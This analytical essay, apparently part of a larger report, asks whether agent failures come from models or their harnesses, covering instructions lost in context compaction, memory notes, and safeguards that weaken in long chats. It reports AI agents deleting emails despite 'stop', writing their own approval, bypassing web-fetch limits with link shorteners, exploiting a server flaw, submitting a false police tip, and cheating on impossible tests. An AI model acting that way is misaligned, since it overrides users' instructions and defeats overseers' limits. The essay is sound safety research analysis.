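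This comparison is a little unfair to people who test models. They could expose the fault by running the model inside its harness for long enough to trigger compaction. A careful model might also ask whether anyone was working on the pool before it started a pump, and defenders of goal-centred alignment have this kind of compensation in mind. The hazard analysis gives testers a reason to try the long session and developers a reason to train the model to ask that question, so they don't have to rely on luck to think of the drain cover.

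Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable production situations, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap is partly reassuring because the models behaved better in production than the tests suggested, but it also means that a score depends on the text around the task as well as on the model.

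STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, and a team that never thinks of the drain cover won't analyse it. Leveson (2003) reports a case in which STPA was more complete than a fault tree, an older method that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The result is encouraging, but Leveson invented STPA, and the comparison did not involve a language model.

### Random errors and industrial accidents

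The system view would gain some support if models mostly failed without pursuing any wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance.

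Suppose a coding agent attempts a repair ten times, and an automatic check scores each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.8. Bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Error-incoherence is variance divided by the sum of the two, 0.16 / 0.20, or 80%. If only one attempt passes, the same calculation gives 10%. The more reliable agent has the higher incoherence because the measure describes the kind of error a system makes, not how often it makes one.

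The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which are all well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, the team collected at least 30 answers to each question. The results are mostly trends:

- Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in every setting.
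- This was not only because hard questions take longer. When the team compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.
- In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy.
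- Averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in proportion to their number, so ten answers left a tenth of it. Bias did not change.

The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

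Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They add that averaging over several attempts worked well for exam questions but usually won't be possible when agents act in the world, because they often can't undo their actions.

It is doubtful how far this applies to agents with goals. The main tasks had known correct answers, and the team believed the training objectives for them were sound, so a hidden or badly specified goal had little opportunity to appear. The team worries that bias would come to dominate where the training objective is poor. Their work gives little support for moving attention away from goals, since they conclude that research on badly specified goals and reward hacking has become relatively more important.

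The study is also less relevant to dropped text than the phrase "industrial accidents" suggests. Given the same noon summary and instructor's request 30 times, the pool's agent might start the pump every time. Measured against what the caretaker wanted, that error would be all bias and no variance, like the error of a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal, so averaging the agent's answers would not help. The study is good evidence that many model errors are not signs of a stable goal, but it doesn't help distinguish a bad goal from a fault in the harness.

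### Claude on live websites

Supporters of both views can find support in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. The report describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

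Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, an Associated Press story, that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

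On a goal-centred reading, the important fact is that Claude went around the restrictions it met. An intent-aligned assistant would have stopped or asked, because it would have realised that Anthropic did not want the task finished that way. Cutting off Claude's internet access protects the websites but doesn't remove its tendency to go around restrictions. Customers also need agents that can use the web, so Anthropic can't rely on the same remedy in its products.

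A system safety engineer would start with how the test was set up. Somebody connected an agent to random live web pages, asked it to make up things to do there, and left it able to submit forms. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), submitting a form on a police site would be an unsafe control action, and nothing in the test prevented it. Removing live access prevents it whether the model would have submitted the form by mistake or deliberately.

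The engineer's reading seems better for the police form, since filling in forms on unfamiliar pages is close to what the task asked for. It has more trouble explaining the link shorteners, because there the system did have a limit and the model found a way past it. A hazard analysis that treats such a limit as reliable will be wrong, so the analyst needs to know how the model itself tends to behave when something blocks it. The remedy doesn't settle the argument, because disconnecting an agent would stop it from misusing websites whatever the cause.

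Anthropic gave both kinds of explanation for some earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company blamed a failure of operational security as well as two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In the three incidents that Anthropic itself had reported, the models reached the internet because the test environment was misconfigured. Combining the two kinds of explanation is probably the most sensible way to account for the October cases too.

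### How far the system extends

The main objection to the system view is that "the system" has no natural boundary. At the pool, it could include the agent and its harness, the caretaker, the instructor, the manager who cut the maintenance staff, the council that set the budget, and the price competition that encouraged early compaction. All of them contributed. If they all belong to the system, the claim that safety is a property of the system doesn't rule out any of them, and an engineer can't use it to decide what to fix.

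Structural explanations are especially open to this complaint. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that a category of risks with mainly structural causes would have vague boundaries. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah observes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

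Leveson's method has a fairly good answer, because the analyst must set the system's boundary first. Electronic Design's *Why current safety analysis methods fail at covering lethal system designs* explains that the first step is to state where the system's responsibilities end, and that everything beyond that point is environment. The pool's analyst could put the agent, the harness, the pump and the staff inside the boundary, and leave the council and the AI market outside. The result is a short list of constraints, each with something or someone to enforce it. The analyst can still treat a tight budget as a condition under which the design has to stay safe.

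The answer is weaker when several organisations share the system, because each may draw the boundary around its own part. The pool's managers can padlock a pump, but they can't check whether the developer's encrypted summary includes the caretaker's rule. The developer could change how it writes summaries, but it doesn't know about the drain. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing about misuse, admit that the question of responsibility becomes "extremely messy" once we stop treating safety as a property of the model. A hazard analysis can show that somebody should have protected the rule, but it can't make any of these organisations take responsibility for doing so.

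## When instructions drop out of a session: is the model or the software around it at fault?

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, after she had told it to wait for her approval. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source platform that lets a model carry out tasks in a person's accounts. According to TechBriefly, the agent had worked well on a low-stakes test inbox for weeks before Yue connected it to her main one.

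Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts on his weblog. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing, told it not to, and then typed "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, and she had to run to her computer to stop it.

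Yue blames compaction, which is plausible but leaves some things unexplained. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it. This may mean little, because Yue had just asked whether it remembered, and a model can easily agree that it does. It is harder to explain why the messages she sent after the deletions began didn't stop the agent. The harness may have held them back while the agent was busy, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If they were right, her messages may have failed because they contained other words too.

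According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, a programmer asked Yue whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake, and she replied, "Rookie mistake tbh". She said weeks of success on a test inbox had made her overconfident. If her account is right, the test could not have revealed the problem, because a small inbox doesn't trigger compaction. She also called the episode "misalignment". By Christiano's definition, it was misalignment only if the agent was no longer trying to do what she wanted, and it may still have been trying even if it had lost her instruction.

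### A re-creation of the inbox

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the failure. They gave an agent an inbox of 460 emails and told it to suggest deletions but not act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. When a session passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced it with a summary. The team ran 20 sessions to that point, then continued each one separately with five scripted messages, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 runs. None of the messages approved any deletion.

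The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 runs. It did so in 28 of the 75 runs where the summary left out the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Five runs shared each summary, so those 25 runs represent only about five summaries and the 8% is a rough figure.

These results make Yue's explanation more credible, but they don't rule out fault in the model. When the team restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 runs. In one, it wrote its own statement of approval. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

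### The same request before and after compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect across nine tasks and seven models. Five tasks depend on an organisation's own rules, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or not buying anything over $100. The other four concern hard safety norms, which cover actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number.

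In each session the agent receives a rule and then does routine work until the history is long enough to compact. The agent is then asked to do something that would break the rule, such as send a contract to an outside lawyer. It must respond with one tool command, which a program checks for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient outside the company. Each model attempted each task three times under every condition, for 1,323 episodes in total.

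No model broke the rule while it was in context. After compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. When Chen gave them no rule, they took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, which shows how ordinary most of these actions are. An assistant that was never given the email rule is just doing its job when it sends the contract to the lawyer, so a violation after compaction is poor evidence of bad motives.

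After compaction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 each broke the rule in 59% of episodes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19% and GLM-5.1 in none. DeepSeek's rate was only 37% with no rule, and Chen concludes that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But the difference is 16 episodes against 10, so it could easily be chance.

Chen then had another model judge whether the rule was still present after compaction. The violation rate was 0% when the rule survived and 38% when the summary dropped it. These figures include some episodes in which Chen deliberately interfered with the session. Three judging models rechecked 81 ordinary compaction episodes by majority vote, with almost the same result. There were no violations in the 18 episodes where the rule survived, and there were violations in 40% of the 63 where it did not.

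In the swimming-pool example, *r* was the probability that the summary keeps the rule and *q* the probability that the model follows a rule it can see. That example assumed that the agent always does the dangerous thing when the rule is missing. If it does so with probability *m* instead, then

violation rate = (1 − *r*)*m* + *r*(1 − *q*)

In Chen's recheck, *r* was 18/81, or 0.22, *q* was 1 and *m* was 0.40, which gives a violation rate of 31%. In the inbox experiment, *r* was 0.25, *q* was 0.92 and *m* was 0.37, which gives 30%. Nearly all the violations in both experiments come from the first term. The main ways to reduce them are therefore to raise *r*, so that rules survive, or to lower *m*, so that the model is more cautious without them. Advocates of the system view would mostly work on *r*, and people who study the model's goals would work on *m* and *q*.

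### Who wrote the summary

To separate the agent's effect from the summary's, Chen had three models write summaries and then tested all three as agents with each model's summaries. This test used only the five organisational rules, with 15 episodes per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
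| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Given the same rules and requests, GLM broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. GLM had looked like the most obedient model in the main experiment, apparently only because it was good at writing summaries that kept the rule.

Both the summariser and the agent affected the violation rate, but the choice of summariser mattered about twice as much. Averaged over agents, the rate ranged from 9% with GLM's summaries to 60% with DeepSeek's. Averaged over summaries, it ranged from 29% with Claude as the agent to 55% with DeepSeek. Chen's claim that violations track the summariser and not the agent is therefore a little too strong.

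Another test with GLM gives the clearest evidence that deleting the rule caused the violations. GLM never broke the rule in an uncompressed session of 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, GLM broke it in 60% of episodes. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to 0%.

The model can be at fault as well as the software, because the summariser is usually a model too, and often the same one. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) kept the harness and the summarising instruction fixed and changed the model. Each agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The summarising instruction explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but GPT-5.3-Codex left an average of 2.73 of the three rules out of each summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and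 Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. So *r* depends partly on the model, and a developer could probably raise it through training.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them, far more than in the other two experiments, probably because Chen forced very short summaries and Wang's team used a weaker model. The summaries dropped 6% of instructions about what to build, but 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a summariser keeps what the agent needs to continue, whereas the agent needs a constraint "only to continue correctly". Yue's instruction was a constraint of this kind.

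In the programming task, agents that cheated started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in context, which counts against blaming compaction for everything. Salle and colleagues add that an agent that is already cheating has little incentive to restate the rule in its summary. In that case, the missing rule would be a result of the cheating.

### Norms from training and rules from users

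In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations of organisational rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of hard safety norms by only 6. The largest rise, 67 points, was for the rule that all emails must be in English. Violations of the rules against disclosing a social security number or switching off a security log did not rise.

This is the best evidence here for working on the model. A norm the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, where no summary can drop it, so *m* stays low however bad the summariser is. But a company's spending limit, or what Summer Yue wants done with her inbox this evening, has to come from text, because a developer can't train a model on every such rule.

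Chen's results also don't show whether training could protect an arbitrary rule. The hard norms come from training, but they also forbid actions that look dangerous to anyone who reads the request, unlike a $120 purchase, so either difference could explain the results.

Where the rule is stored matters as well. Chen delivered the same rules in four ways and then compacted the session:

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
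|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| Instruction from the user | 50 points |
| Memory entry loaded into the session | 45 points |
| Output of a tool | 33 points |

Instructions in the system message, which the product maker usually writes, were well preserved because harnesses commonly exclude that message from compaction. Users' instructions are in the conversation, which does get compressed, so users, who have the least control over compaction, are also the least protected from it.

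### Putting the rule back

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, keeps the rules in a separate list, like the one suggested for the swimming pool. After every compaction, the harness reinserts each rule word for word and checks that it is still there. This uses about 47 tokens each time. With pinning, violations fell to 0% for all seven models.

Chen also tested permitted requests, such as an email to a colleague or a purchase under the limit, because repeatedly rereading a rule could make an agent refuse too much. Agents completed 99% of these requests with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was in an ordinary uncompressed history.

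The harness can only pin a rule it has recognised as a rule. Wang and colleagues tested this step by having a small model read every user message and keep a list of lasting instructions. It caught between 90% and 95% of them, depending on the type of session, while ordinary compaction kept 17% on average. It did worst with rules about what the agent may do, catching 88% of them. At these rates, a product with millions of users would still lose a lot of instructions.

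Reinserting a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it, as the 13 deletions after a restated instruction show. The inbox agent probably had a harder task than Chen's agents, because it had to keep following its instruction through hundreds of emails, while they faced a single request that plainly conflicted with a rule. For deletions, a stronger fix is for the software to refuse the command until the user clicks to approve it. Wang's team deliberately left out such a check.

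*Governance Decay* has one author, and its main results rest on 27 episodes for each model and condition. Chen's own larger run, with five models and 1,080 episodes, found a rise of 37 points, so small samples are probably not a serious problem. The aggressive compression is a bigger problem. As Chen cut the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The headline figure of 30% therefore applies to very short summaries, and a product with longer ones should do better after a single compaction. But long sessions go through many compactions, and violations in one of Chen's tests reached 78% after four.

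### Rules that weaken without disappearing

A rule can also survive compaction in a weaker form. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) calls the loss of a rule "eviction" and a change in its meaning "semantic weakening". If a summary turned "delete nothing until I approve" into "the user wants care with deletions", a quick check would still find a rule about deletions, but the agent could delete without approval. The paper's experiments found evidence of both failures. The test for weakening was whether a rule's wording after compaction still set the same limits on what the agent could do.

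A model can follow a rule less often as a session goes on, even if the rule's text stays the same. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a software debugging session and left them in view. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number every time.

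Three of the four models with detailed data showed this pattern, and the fourth, Gemma 4 31B, kept almost all the rules throughout. In the formula above, *q* fell for prohibitions as the session grew, with *r* fixed at 1. But a ban on bullet points is a trivial rule, and the final request was for a long incident report, which lends itself to bullet points. Gamage argues that serious prohibitions can be expected to fade in the same way, but did not test any.

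If that is right, prohibitions can fail in two ways. Summaries drop them more often than other instructions, and models follow them less reliably in long sessions even when the text remains.

### Safeguards in long conversations

The hard norms in Chen's experiment survived compaction, but its sessions were short. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Several families have sued AI companies over chatbot conversations that ended in a death.

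OpenAI attributes the failure to the model. But ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, so in some cases the model may no longer have had the message in which the person first mentioned suicide. OpenAI's statement doesn't distinguish between these two causes, which need different fixes.

Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. This suggests that training can fix much of the problem, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the published comparison concerns people who ask outright for instructions for suicide or self-harm.

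People often mention distress indirectly. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used a 21-turn conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and shows five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. The signs either all came in the last message or were spread over the conversation. Support workers from a London mental health service decided what a good reply would be, ranging from a gentle suggestion to seek help to setting the task aside. The models received the whole conversation every time.

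| Model | Replies that met the standard, signs in one message | Replies that met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The input was complete and both versions had the same number of turns, so neither truncation nor length explains the difference. The models had the facts but failed to connect them. The support workers expected almost the same reply in both versions. Claude's much smaller decline suggests the failure is not built into the technology. Peart and colleagues think developers' guidelines on weighing a user's wellbeing against the user's request may explain it, but they can't confirm this.

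Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions, filters and memory that a product would add, so a deployed system might do better or worse. Their experiment also doesn't show that safeguards weaken over time, which was OpenAI's concern. As evidence of that, they cite a 2026 study by Kalinich and colleagues, who inserted statements into real therapy transcripts at different points, up to 200 turns in. Models flagged suicidal statements less reliably when they came later in the transcript.

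### An experiment that would decide more

There is good evidence that something outside the acting model can cause an agent to break a rule, since GLM broke rules far more often when another model had written the summary. There is also fairly good evidence that norms from training survive a compaction that removes written rules. A developer can't tell from either finding how far a better model could make up for a bad summary, because nobody in these experiments trained a model to keep an arbitrary rule, and no agent learned that part of its history was gone.

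A more decisive experiment would compare two versions of the same model on one harmless-looking rule, such as the $100 spending limit. One version would learn the rule in training, and the other would only read it at the start of the session. Both would work through long, realistic sessions with a normal summariser, and the researchers would select the sessions in which the summary dropped the rule. In half of those, the harness would show the agent a notice that earlier messages were missing and might have contained instructions.

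If the trained version kept to the limit, then Chen's gap between hard norms and organisational rules would be due more to training than to how dangerous the requests looked. If the notice made the other version ask before buying, then a careful model could protect users when instructions are lost, as long as the harness notified it of the loss. If the untrained version spent the money anyway, product makers would have to preserve such rules or enforce them in software. The researchers should also run uncompressed sessions of the same length, because some agents would probably break the limit even with the rule still in their context.

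## When a system forgets between sessions, or remembers too much

Unless a product has some form of memory, the model can't use anything the user wrote in earlier conversations. This protects privacy and keeps old mistakes out of new work, but it can also keep the model from recognizing that somebody is in danger.

### Warning signs in separate conversations

In a hypothetical case, a man tells a chat assistant on Monday that he feels like a burden to his family. On Wednesday, in a new conversation, he mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends. On Friday, in a third, he wants help with a letter asking his sister to take his dog for good. People also write such letters when they move abroad, so an assistant that receives only Friday's message has little reason to ask how he is, though anyone who had read all three conversations would ask.

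Suppose that one user in 1,000 is at serious risk, and that each of these signs is ten times as common among people at risk as among everyone else. One sign raises the probability of serious risk from 0.1% to about 1%, and three independent signs raise it to about 50%. A system that receives one conversation at a time never has grounds for an estimate above about 1%, however good its model is. Real signs overlap, so three of them would raise the probability by less, but the system would still lack most of the evidence.

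Clinicians rely heavily on a patient's history when assessing suicide risk. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, report that earlier attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to this history. Even people who know the history predict suicide poorly. They quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

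Deaths caused by forgetting are harder to find. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. The log of her conversations runs to nearly 1,800 pages. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. NPR's account doesn't show that ChatGPT lacked her earlier messages, so the case isn't evidence against statelessness. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that AI tools fail to connect people at risk with the right kind of help. Longer memory alone would not solve that problem.

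### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes a narrow kind of memory for cases like the man with the dog. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier context that bears on a serious risk. It writes them only in rare, high-risk situations, currently those involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses the notes only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI says they are not for personalisation or long-term memory.

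Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for "a limited time" but doesn't specify how long. It also doesn't say in the announcement whether users can read, correct or delete them.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult cases in which the risk became clear only gradually. It reported these improvements in how often the model gave the intended safe response:

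| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. If the 50% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and far more people would still get an unsafe reply in the first case.

At the same time, OpenAI trained the model to recognise warning signs that build up over a conversation and to use the summaries carefully. The gains across conversations therefore combine the effects of memory and training, and they don't show how much harm the lack of memory had been causing. In the tests within one conversation, the model presumably already had the earlier messages, so most of that improvement probably came from training it to use them better.

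Still, the notes probably explain some of the gain across conversations, because training can't make a model respond to a message it never receives. Without the notes, the model would have to treat every letter about a dog as a possible emergency to catch the real ones. OpenAI could separate the effect of the notes from that of training by running the retrained model on the same cases with and without the notes. It has already made that comparison for ordinary chats, and users had no meaningful preference either way.

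In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality score is more worrying because a mistake in a summary can carry over into the user's later conversations, where the model may no longer have the original words to check it against.

### Notes that spread beyond their purpose

General-purpose memory is riskier than OpenAI's safety summaries, because an agent may apply what it learned in one task to a very different one. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six recent models, five from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The agents wrote their own notes during harmless work, with no attacker involved.

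In the first experiment, agents did 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The team then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. A judging model rated the stakes at a median of 2 out of 10 for the chores and 9 for the 300 later tasks. In one example, an agent that had noted "do not ask for confirmation" after a clean-up later sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

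Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Liang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of scope. A note saved from a session is too broad if its wording covers situations to which the user's preference does not apply. The note "do not ask for confirmation" covers everything, although the user's remark was about one clean-up. If an agent follows such a note exactly, its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of later tasks that fall outside the original context. A judging model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them.

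More accurate notes would help but wouldn't be enough. When the team also gave agents the raw transcript of the chore, which contains the user's remark in its original setting, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes. So the problem lies partly in how the model writes notes and partly in how it applies what it reads. A product maker could reduce the first problem by changing the note-taking instructions, but the second probably needs training by the developer.

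These notes recorded a permission without its limits, much as the summaries in the compaction experiments kept the task but left out the prohibitions.

The team found the same pattern in other kinds of work:

- After users had asked for kindness in a painful period, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of comparisons, up from 21%.
- After users had complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, Opus 4.7 found false flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.
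- After agents had correctly updated outdated software tests, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, up from 29%. The tests in this benchmark contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by breaking it.

Better models may not outgrow the problem. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, barely changed on ImpossibleBench, going from 18% to 19%, but it found false flaws in 54% of sound arguments after the complaints about feedback. Among the Sonnet and Opus models, the newer ones cheated more with memory than the older ones.

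These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because Liang and colleagues chose later tasks to which the user's original preference did not apply, and their harness loaded the note every time. Many real notes would be useful or irrelevant.

Memory can also cause harm as ordinary records pile up. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight memory designs with an agent that had no memory, using simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar. It gives the example of an assistant that answers a diabetic patient's question about medication using another diabetic patient's records.

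Simply counting violations over time would have been misleading. In a real archive of Enron emails, violations rose even for the agent without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. The team therefore gave each agent the same 40 test messages as its memory grew, and counted a violation only if the agent without memory had answered safely. Designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%. A design that kept only recent material often stayed between 10% and 20%, however much history it had processed. The comparison between designs is a good reason to prefer short memories and supports OpenAI's decision to put a time limit on its summaries, although the test messages were not a sample of normal traffic.

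When a user is unwell, more conversation history may also worsen the chatbot's behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that memory can help sustain delusions from one conversation to the next. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found that concerning chatbot behaviour increased as simulated conversations went on. Starting a new conversation without memory may interrupt that process, though the study did not test this.

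### When a partial memory is worse than none

Memory can also do harm by keeping a conclusion but losing the reasons for it. Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, tested this with simple sums. A customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each, which comes to $46. A false remark that the pens cost $27 in all leads the model to a total of $55. A "lossy" memory then carries the $55 into a new session without the prices. The user says the pens subtotal is wrong and asks for a recheck.

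No model can work out the right total without the prices, so the safe response is to admit this. With an empty memory, Grok 4.3 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so every time. With the lossy memory, Grok gave a wrong total in 57% of trials and Llama in 17%. The lossy memory was worse than an empty one for four of the eight models tested. The other four, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases, so the paper's subtitle, "A Lossy Memory Is Worse Than an Empty One", is accurate for only half of the models in that test.

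The cautious results depended on an interface that let the models decline to answer. When Kwon repeated the test on six models with a required number field, as many software tools have, they gave the inherited wrong total in 49% to 100% of trials. With an empty memory, the models entered other wrong numbers in the field, but never that one. A product maker can therefore turn a harmless gap in memory into a wrong order or payment by leaving out an "I don't know" option.

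The remedy is to keep the source information in the note and leave out the conclusion. When a note of the same length listed items and prices, Llama and Grok recovered the right total in 99% to 100% of trials. When Kwon had a model write such notes from a transcript instead of preparing them by hand, the success rate fell to between 49% and 88%, depending on the task and the model reading the notes.

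Even this remedy can fail without anyone noticing. When the list was too long for the note, Opus 4.8 added up the items that remained and presented the result as complete in all 96 trials. After Kwon added a line saying how many items the note had kept, Opus mentioned the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96. Llama did so in only 6. A strong model can therefore compensate, at least in arithmetic, when the harness indicates that something is missing.

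Kwon's distinction also applies to the warfarin case, where the summary kept a conclusion (keep leafy green intake steady) but lost its source (the warfarin). A model that knew about the warfarin could also have worked out the danger of ibuprofen.

Kwon planted the errors and prepared most of the notes by hand. When Llama made its own mistakes on ten problems, it did not repeat any of them from a lossy memory. Distress is also much harder to reduce to a source than a shopping list is. But the principle seems useful for safety summaries. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a character's despairing speech. If the note records only that the novelist is at risk, she can't easily correct it later, whereas a later model can detect the mistake if the note records what she wrote and what she said it was for.

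### What people want an assistant to forget

A safety summary contains the kind of information that many people would rather an assistant did not keep. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, asked 146 people in the United States about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something. From 179 incidents, they derived 15 categories of information, including health, emotionally vulnerable disclosures, negative self-image and traumatic experiences. The team recruited people who had already wanted an AI to forget something, so the study doesn't show how common the wish is.

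Many of these people had needed to disclose the information to get help, and some had written while distressed or short of sleep. One participant in a later test treated emotional disclosures like diary entries that were fine to share at the time but that the AI shouldn't bring up again. If people expect an assistant to keep such things, some may stop confiding in it, leaving it with no warning signs to remember. None of these studies measured that effect, but it could cancel part of the benefit of safety summaries.

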